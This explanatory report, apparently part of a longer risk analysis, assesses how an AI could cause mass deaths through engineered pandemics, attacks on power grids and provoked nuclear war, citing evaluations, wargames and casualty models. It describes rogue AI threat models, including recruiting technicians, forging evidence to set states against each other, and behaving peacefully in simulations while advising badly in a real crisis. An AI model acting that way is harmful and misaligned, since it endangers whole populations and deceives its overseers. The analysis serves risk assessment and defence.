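Developers have become more confident that their models could help an attacker. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added extra protections as a precaution (Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its tests showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift, meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

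Dangerous biological knowledge is hard to restrict because it also helps cure people. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed a common blood-pressure drug after studying snake venom. A capable attacker can present dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous requests and answers, and when one flags something, a less capable model takes over. In August Anthropic retrained the classifiers and cut these interruptions by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Professional work in fields such as virology remained blocked.

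This leaves many legitimate researchers without the best model, so Anthropic gives some of them a separate version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

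Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, concludes with some uncertainty that the model had reached the lower level but not the higher.

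Version 5.2 saves experts a great deal of time but does not yet replace them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on a difficult biology problem for 16 hours. Of 16 participants, 13 thought they could not have done the task in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher level, but doubts that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a model reaching it.

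Outsiders have mostly had to take such judgements on trust. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but objected that it may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with no third-party check. OpenAI, however, let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable in biology but was not a sudden jump over earlier ones.

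Safeguards also fail in ordinary ways. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on 133 million of its contractors' conversations. Anthropic also found unnamed people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to a news story carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station. A company's filters cover only its own models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialised biology programs in which 61.5% of those that the assessors considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone could copy them.

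### An AI acting alone

All the uplift trials measure how much AI helps a person who wants to do something. None tested an AI pursuing a plan of its own. Such an AI would have plenty of knowledge but could not do the physical work itself, so it would have to rely on people it could not supervise in person.

The results for beginners are therefore a poor guide, because an AI with money could hire trained technicians, who would easily do tasks that the students failed. But trained technicians are also more likely to recognise a dangerous job. The trials also leave out, for good reason, much of what an attack would require, including getting the materials, equipping a laboratory, handling a pathogen that could kill the staff, and avoiding police attention.

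Automated laboratories come closest to letting an AI do physical experiments without people. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and direct the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked the supplies and dealt with several breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI now tries to measure how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 can do on its own, but the tests use a simulated laboratory and harmless organisms.

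An AI working alone would also need to decide what to try next when an experiment fails. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genetics laboratories. It gave AI agents the evidence that the scientists had at the time and compared each agent's choice with what the laboratory did. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A laboratory's choice is not always the best one available, so an agent may lose marks for a good idea.

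These are weaknesses of 2026 models. A slightly superhuman AI would do far better at the thinking involved, including much of the judgement that *LabBench* tests. The main remaining obstacles would be laboratory work and release, which both depend on the people the AI could recruit.

### How many people a pandemic could kill

Past pandemics give a sense of scale. The last column of the table applies each death rate to today's population of 8.3 billion.

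| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of population | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–51 | Tens of millions | 30–50% of Europe | 2.5–4.2 billion |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | About 50 million | About 2.8% of the world | About 230 million |
| Covid-19, 2020–21 | About 15 million | About 0.2% of the world | About 16 million |

Estimates of deaths in the 1918 pandemic range from 17 million to 100 million. A repeat of that pandemic at the central estimate would reach little more than a quarter of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Only the Black Death passed that threshold, in a society that had no antibiotics and didn't know what caused the disease.

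The higher thresholds would be hard for a disease to reach. The share of people a disease kills directly equals the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. If it infected 60% of the world and killed half of them, 30% of humanity would die, or about 2.5 billion people. To kill 90%, it would have to infect more than 90% of people and kill more than 90% of those it infected, unless hunger and the collapse of hospitals and other services killed many of the rest.

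People who expect very high mortality reply that nobody designed the diseases of the past. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing people is at most a side effect, but a designer could aim to kill. RAND's analysis, summarised in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, found pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though isolated communities were an obstacle.

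Natural pathogens are usually thought to face a trade-off between killing and spreading, because people who are very ill tend to stay in bed and meet fewer others, and people who die quickly stop infecting anyone. There are exceptions, and the Black Death is a large one. The trade-off also protects less against a deliberate attacker, who does not have to start from what evolution has favoured. But the attacker would still have to make a pathogen that works in the human body, and could not find out how it spreads through a population without releasing it. After release, the pathogen would keep evolving, and evolution would again favour spread over killing. Nobody knows how much room these limits leave an attacker, so the trade-off makes extreme death tolls less likely but does not rule them out.

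### How far the defences hold

Of the defences against a pandemic, isolation depends least on knowing what the disease is. If each infected person would normally infect R others, an epidemic shrinks once people cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R. That threshold is two-thirds for R = 3 and 90% for R = 10. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and kept Covid deaths very low until it had vaccinated most adults. People facing a disease that killed half its victims would surely take more care than they did with Covid. Isolation should therefore work well even against a deliberate attacker, at least for people who can stay at home. Nurses, farmers and power-station staff can't, and they would need good masks and clean air at work. If too many of them fell ill or refused to come in, isolation itself would become dangerous, because people at home would still need medical care, food and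 electricity.

Early detection leaves more time for every other response. Hospitals report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for genetic traces of disease. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it five doublings earlier, with 1/32 as many cases. Detection is less certain for an attack than for a natural outbreak, because an attacker can choose when and where to begin and may study how the authorities look for outbreaks. But severe illness is hard to hide for long once people start arriving at hospitals.

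Vaccines are slower. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, an American volunteer received the first trial dose of one vaccine on 16 March, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised vaccines for general use that December. Governments and drug companies now hope to cut this to 100 days. But if cases double every four days and nobody slows the spread, a single case becomes more than 33 million in that time. Scientists have also failed for decades to make vaccines against some natural diseases. After an attack, vaccines may save people whom isolation has protected until then, but they would arrive too late to prevent a disaster by themselves.

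Before anyone falls ill, companies that make DNA to order can check each order and who placed it. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. These checks work best against lone attackers and small groups, and they would also hinder an AI that relied on commercial suppliers, but they do little against a government. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence and concludes that states mostly have to be deterred. It is hard to see how to deter an AI in the same way, since it has no cities or population to lose.

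AI can also help defenders. It can search health records for odd patterns, help design treatments and watch other AIs for signs of a plot, as one LessWrong participant expected. Defenders would probably have many more copies of the AI than an attacker, and could use them openly. But scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the genetic sequence, and trials and manufacturing then took months, so faster thinking would have saved little time on the design.

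The lack of robots may therefore hurt the defenders more than the attacker. An attacker needs a small amount of skilled physical work, done once, while the defenders need billions of masks and doses, and people to deliver them. But the defenders can ask for help in public, and most people would want to give it.

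## Attacks on power, communications and other infrastructure

An AI would face fewer physical obstacles in attacking infrastructure than in starting a pandemic, because it could do most of the work from a computer, against machines already in place. But shutting down a power station kills few people directly. Most deaths would come from going too long without heating, clean water, medical care or food, so the death toll would depend mainly on how long repairs took.

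### How a blackout kills

Most essential services keep some reserves. Hospitals have generators, water companies have full tanks, and shops and homes have food. These reserves run out one after another as an outage goes on. The times below are rough and assume a blackout too wide for neighbouring regions to help much.

| Length of outage | What begins to fail | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
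| Hours | Heating, cooling, lifts, medical equipment at home | People on breathing machines, or in extreme heat or cold |
| Days | Mobile phones, card payments, fuel pumps, water pressure | Hospital patients, and people burning fuel indoors to keep warm |
| Weeks | Sewage treatment, refrigerated medicines, food deliveries | People who need dialysis or insulin, and the very old |
| Months | Farming, food processing, production of medicines and spare parts | Almost everyone in a city |

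These services also depend on each other. Repair crews need phones and diesel, phone masts need electricity, and many power stations need gas delivered by electrically powered equipment. During the Texas blackout of 2021, power cuts at gas facilities reduced the fuel reaching power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage. A communications failure alone kills far fewer people, but it slows everything else down. When the Canadian network Rogers broke down for about a day in 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service, some could not reach 911, and card payments failed across the country.

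The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI agents to cause such accidents as companies connect them to these systems. An AI could therefore cause a blackout by mistake. But the damaging incidents Jackson considers plausible cost from millions to billions of dollars, and all fall well short of a national or global catastrophe.

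### Deaths in real blackouts

The best way to measure deaths from a blackout is to count excess deaths, meaning those above the number normally expected. In August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in North America. New York City had roughly 90 excess deaths, although the power was back in about a day. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, some for several days. State officials counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold, while BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by analyzing excess deaths.

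Puerto Rico had a much longer blackout after Hurricane Maria wrecked its grid in September 2017. Crews took about 11 months to reconnect everyone. The official death toll was at first 64, but researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the about five months after the storm. A household survey led by Harvard researchers gave an estimate of 4,645 by the end of the year, with a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. Households in the survey went an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without running water. They blamed about a third of the deaths they reported on delayed or interrupted medical care.

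| Event | Excess deaths | Share of population | Same share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About 90 | 0.001% | About 90,000 |
| Texas, 2021 | About 700 | 0.002% | About 200,000 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | About 3,000 | 0.09% | About 7.5 million |

A global catastrophe would require a death rate about 110 times Puerto Rico's. The storms directly killed some of the people counted in the table, so it overstates the effect of losing power. But Puerto Ricans received generators, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, and more than 100,000 of them left the island. If many countries lost power together, there would be less help to send and fewer places to go.

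Yemen went without most of its public grid for much longer after war broke out in 2015. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, or a little over 1% of the population. This includes people killed in the fighting, but nearly 60% of the deaths were from causes such as hunger and disease. Many Yemenis bought solar panels, and aid agencies brought in food. But most Yemenis lived in the countryside and had never had a reliable electricity supply, so a large modern city would probably suffer more.

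### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

People who warn about attacks on the grid often say that a year-long blackout would kill up to 90% of Americans. The figure goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's forthcoming novel *One Second After*, in which such an attack leaves 90% of Americans dead within a year, and asked whether this was realistic.

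William Graham, who chaired a government commission on the threat, answered that a 90% death toll was in the right range. He said the country had no experience of losing its infrastructure, but that about 30 million people, then a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a mainly rural economy. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, later presented 90% as the commission's estimate. The figure is therefore based on a novel and a rough comparison with the past, not on a model of who would die and why.

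The comparison does not even support 90%. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 but 76 million in 1900, when very few homes had electricity. If the country could support only 76 million people, 22% of today's 340 million would survive. But Americans in 1900 had horses, wells and farming skills that few of their descendants have.

Americans today, however, have far more food. The country harvests nearly 400 million tonnes of maize a year, much of it for animals and fuel. A person can get about 2,400 calories a day from 250 kilograms of grain a year, so feeding 340 million people would take 85 million tonnes. Getting the grain to cities and keeping the water clean would be harder. Even with enough food, most of the about half a million Americans who need dialysis and the around two million who have type 1 diabetes would not live long without treatment.

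If the whole United States had no electricity or outside help for a year, tens of millions of deaths would be plausible, though nobody has a reliable figure. But a blackout that long and widespread is the least likely part of this scenario. Even if 90% of Americans died, that would be about 306 million people, or 3.7% of humanity. To reach the 10% threshold, an attacker would have to cut power to much of the world for months. Roughly 700 million people already have no electricity at home, so they would suffer less directly, although many depend on imported food and medicine.

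### What AI can break into

AI has become much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had passed its hardest test (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing and building it with help from a security firm, and did not deliberately leave a way in. To pass, the models had to take over an administrator's account in the research division.

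*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Both Astra models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

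*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and trying to remove them. A setup error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers meant to block the way. The network was small and had no real users, unlike almost any real company's.

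Other tests also show rapid improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gave the model 226 challenges built on real systems. It solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI thinks its own results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

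An attacker has to find a software flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at these two skills separately in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially released only to selected organisations. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

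The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may have found more because they searched more. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

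Fewer tests have involved the control systems that run physical equipment. The Decoder reported that in April Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulation of the industrial control technology used in power plants and factories. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Researchers at a US national laboratory have used Claude to imitate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study the attacks. According to Anthropic, the researchers estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks.

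Criminals and spies are using AI too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but all of them used known weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. No cyberattack is known to have killed nearly as many people as the blackout in Puerto Rico.

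### From a company network to a national grid

The United States has nearly 3,000 electric utilities. If every utility's network were as easy to enter as the one in AISI's test, breaking into all of them at $168 each would cost about half a million dollars, so money would not be the obstacle. After getting in, an attacker would still have to operate machinery, cause damage and keep control once somebody noticed, none of which the models had to do in AISI's test.

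Utilities try to separate the computers that control equipment from their office computers, but they do not always succeed. Equipment varies from plant to plant, so an attacker who understands one plant may have to start again at the next. Some safety devices are mechanical and cannot be controlled by computer. An attack is also hard to rehearse, because a mistake on a live system may alert the staff and a simulation will leave out many of the plant's oddities. The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, so a collapse in one would not necessarily spread to the others.

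In some ways, though, real infrastructure is easier to attack than AISI's network. Utilities keep old equipment for decades, and they may delay software updates that require stopping the machines. Many also buy from the same suppliers, so one flaw may exist in many places. A slightly superhuman AI could use copies of itself to study many utilities at once. It might well be able to cause blackouts in several countries on the same day, but keeping the power off for months is much harder.

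### Manual operation and repair

In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within about six hours. The companies' computer systems took months to recover, but their customers had electricity in the meantime. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), a POWER Magazine article from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, warns that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while utilities need months to recover. The Ukrainian case shows that utilities can still supply power during such a recovery.

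Ukrainian crews have since dealt with much worse. From October 2022 Russia repeatedly bombed the country's power stations and substations, and the crews kept restoring at least part of the supply through the winters that followed. They had help and spare parts from abroad, which might not be available in a global attack. Some highly automated utilities would also struggle, because they employ fewer people who can run the equipment by hand.

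Computer attacks can break machines as well as switch them off. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran. Some heavy electrical equipment is made to order and takes more than a year to replace, so widespread physical damage would be far more serious than a shutdown.

A hurricane passes, but an AI could attack again during the repairs. Suppose people have power for an average of U days before each successful attack and then need R days to restore it. The share of the time they have electricity is

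U / (U + R)

If U is 30 days and repairs take one day, they have power 97% of the time. If repairs take 30 days, the figure falls to 50%, and at 300 days it falls to 9%. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once if the damage takes a year to repair, whereas monthly attacks that each take a day to repair are a nuisance. Defenders can also make U longer by disconnecting equipment from the network after the first attack so that the AI can no longer reach it, though the grid would then run less efficiently.

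### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

Repairs also depend on governments understanding what has happened. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran to see how American officials might respond to an attack by AI. Each lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. One group was all current and former officials, while in another, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

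In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through systems around the world and were taking over factories. They had not communicated, and their motives were unknown.

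The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition, and if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could not do all of these together, so a wrong guess in the first week could lose the help they needed most or start a war. They found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

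In all four exercises, the players wanted to shut down the affected equipment but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed the cooperation of many private companies, some of them foreign. Some players suggested physical off switches, since a compromised machine might not respond to a shutdown command sent over the network. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks needed to coordinate a response. All four groups wanted backup systems for essentials such as food, finance and health care, in case the existing ones could not be recovered.

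The players also looked for ways to fight back against the AI, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would have damaged some of the infrastructure they were trying to save. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

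The exercises are useful evidence about how unprepared the government was in 2025, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could carry out such an attack. The scenario assumed that the agents had spread everywhere. It also gave the players only two hours, whereas real engineers would have been working on the problem all week.

### The attacker's own electricity

A long blackout would also threaten the computers the AI was running on. Data centres have backup generators, but these need fuel, and how long the AI could run without the grid would depend on the equipment and supplies people had left in place. The AI might try to spare the regions that contain its data centres, but electricity and data networks cross regional borders, so a failure elsewhere could spread to them. Investigators would also notice which regions still had power, and could send people to cut off the power to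 those data centres by hand.

An AI that needed its computers to keep running would gain more from causing or threatening a short blackout than from a long one, because it could turn the power back on once it had what it wanted.

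## War fought with weapons that already exist

In a war, trained people would do most of the killing, on orders, with weapons their governments have already built, whereas an AI that attacked the power grid would be working against the people who run it. According to Scientific American, nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Crews maintain these weapons and practise firing them, so an AI trying to start a nuclear war would not need robots.

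Only a nuclear war seems likely to reach the threshold for a global catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, a little over 3% of the world's population at the time. The same share of today's population would be about 270 million people.

AI could help cause such a war in three main ways. A government could give AI authority over weapons, AI could mislead or badly advise leaders during a crisis, or it could make one state believe that another had attacked it.

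### AI with authority over weapons

An AI in charge of a government's weapons would need very little skill to start a war, but the government would first have to put it in charge. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, officers check that the order is genuine, and no member of a missile crew can fire alone. The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision. Its Perimeter system could pass on a launch order if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to decide whether to launch.

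An AI that tried to take control without permission would have to enter systems that armed forces keep apart from public networks, and then deceive crews who check their orders. AISI's tests on a simulated company network are weak evidence that it could.

Conventional weapons have looser rules than nuclear weapons. The United States promises "human control" in nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2026). Human judgement need not mean that a person approves every shot.

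*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which countries program drones to retaliate whenever somebody crosses a "red line". One counterattack crosses another red line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. But the scenario involves tens of millions of drones and countries that have automated much of their industry, so it is set later than the period considered here.

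AI could contribute to a mass catastrophe with today's weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons might strike sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. People would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they would be responding to an attack by a machine.

### AI that misleads or advises leaders

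An AI without authority over weapons could still cause a catastrophe by influencing the people who have it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in a September speech that the worst nuclear risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026).

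Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, warns that an AI system might report an attack that is not happening. Older systems have raised such false alarms. In 1979 American computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because training data had got into the live system. Officers found that other sensors had detected nothing. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

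How seriously a leader should take an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Let p be that earlier probability, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm when there is none. After an alarm, the probability that the attack is real is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Suppose the warning system has a 99% chance of raising an alarm if there is an attack (d) and a 0.1% chance if there isn't (f). If the leader had thought the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises it to about 9%, but if the leader had thought it was 1 in 100, an alarm raises it to about 91%. An AI that wrote the leader's intelligence summaries could therefore make a false alarm far more convincing by making an attack seem more likely beforehand, without tampering with the warning system.

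To start such a war on purpose, the AI would need a trusted place in intelligence or military planning, and its users would have to miss what it was doing. They might do so because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Separate sensors, rival agencies and advisers who disagree all act as checks, but these weaken if every agency relies on the same AI, and they take time. A missile launched from a submarine can arrive in about 15 minutes, leaving a president only minutes to decide whether to fire back before it lands.

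### AI that sets states against each other

An AI with no role in government could try to convince one state that another had attacked it. It might forge documents and recordings, or carry out a cyberattack and frame the other state for it. This work is done on a computer, and a slightly superhuman AI should be good at it.

People have already carried out cruder deceptions of this kind. In 2016 a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat led Pakistan's defence minister to publicly remind Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. In 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. Neither incident led to fighting.

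Governments usually investigate before they attack a nuclear power. When a missile killed two people in a Polish village in November 2022, it was first reported to be Russian, which would have meant an attack on a NATO country. Within a day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. An AI's fake evidence would have to match what governments learned from their own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. The accused government would also deny responsibility, perhaps over a direct line.

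False evidence works better on leaders who already expect the worst. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of mistaken intelligence about its weapons, but they already regarded Iraq as an enemy, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An AI's best opportunity would be a crisis between two states that were already close to war. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises, players who blamed China for a cyberattack carried out by an AI considered the attack an act of war.

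### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to see how readily they escalate a crisis. The best-known early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, is described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Five models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model was tested ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 simulations.

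Four of the models had been through safety training, and nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of their actions. GPT-4-Base had not been through that training, and nuclear attacks made up about 7% of its actions. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a clear tendency to de-escalate later.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment with one small model and found its behaviour easy to change. Telling it to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict the use of such models in national security were premature. But if fewer than 50 words of instructions can reduce escalation this much, other instructions could presumably increase it.

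Newer models also played a longer and harsher game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

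Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser escalation that the game's random accidents turned into all-out war. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

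Models showed much more restraint when they answered single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. When asked the same escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

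These results are closer to Payne's than they look, because Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The set-up probably explains the rest of the gap, since Payne's models were playing to win, often against a deadline.

The experiments are poor predictors of what an AI would advise a real president. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. They cite a 2024 wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it had no nuclear options. Small changes also greatly affect the results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

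In the experiments by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, no human leader had to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. The experiments also measured what models do by default. An AI trying to start a war could behave peacefully in every simulation and give bad advice only in a real crisis.

### Deaths from nuclear war and famine

The explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, but famine might kill far more. Burning cities produce black soot. Sunlight heats the soot and the air around it, which can lift the smoke into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Winds spread it around the world, where it blocks some of the sunlight for years. The weather becomes colder and drier, growing seasons shorten, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

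Lili Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) estimated the effects using models of the climate, crops and fisheries. The table shows four of their six scenarios, with percentages based on the 2010 population of 6.7 billion that they used.

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
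| India and Pakistan | 250 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India and Pakistan | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In the war between the United States and Russia, world food production falls by about 90% within three to four years. Losing 80% of today's population would mean about 6.6 billion deaths.

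The famine figures come from a calculation of how many people the remaining food could support. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade stopped and that people ate half the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country gave as many people as possible just enough food to survive and gave everyone else nothing. The calculation leaves out new food sources and a switch to hardier crops, which would reduce deaths, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

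Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 weapons, like the smallest war in the table. They found that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would get that high, too little to cause a nuclear winter. Other climate scientists, including Xia's co-author Alan Robock, replied that the simulated area contained far less flammable material than a crowded South Asian city.

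Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending largely on the amount of fuel. Smoke from fires with plenty of fuel rose high and cooled the climate for years, while smoke from fires with less fuel stayed low and was removed by rain within weeks. The choice of targets therefore matters, because an attack on missile silos in open country would burn much less than an attack on cities.

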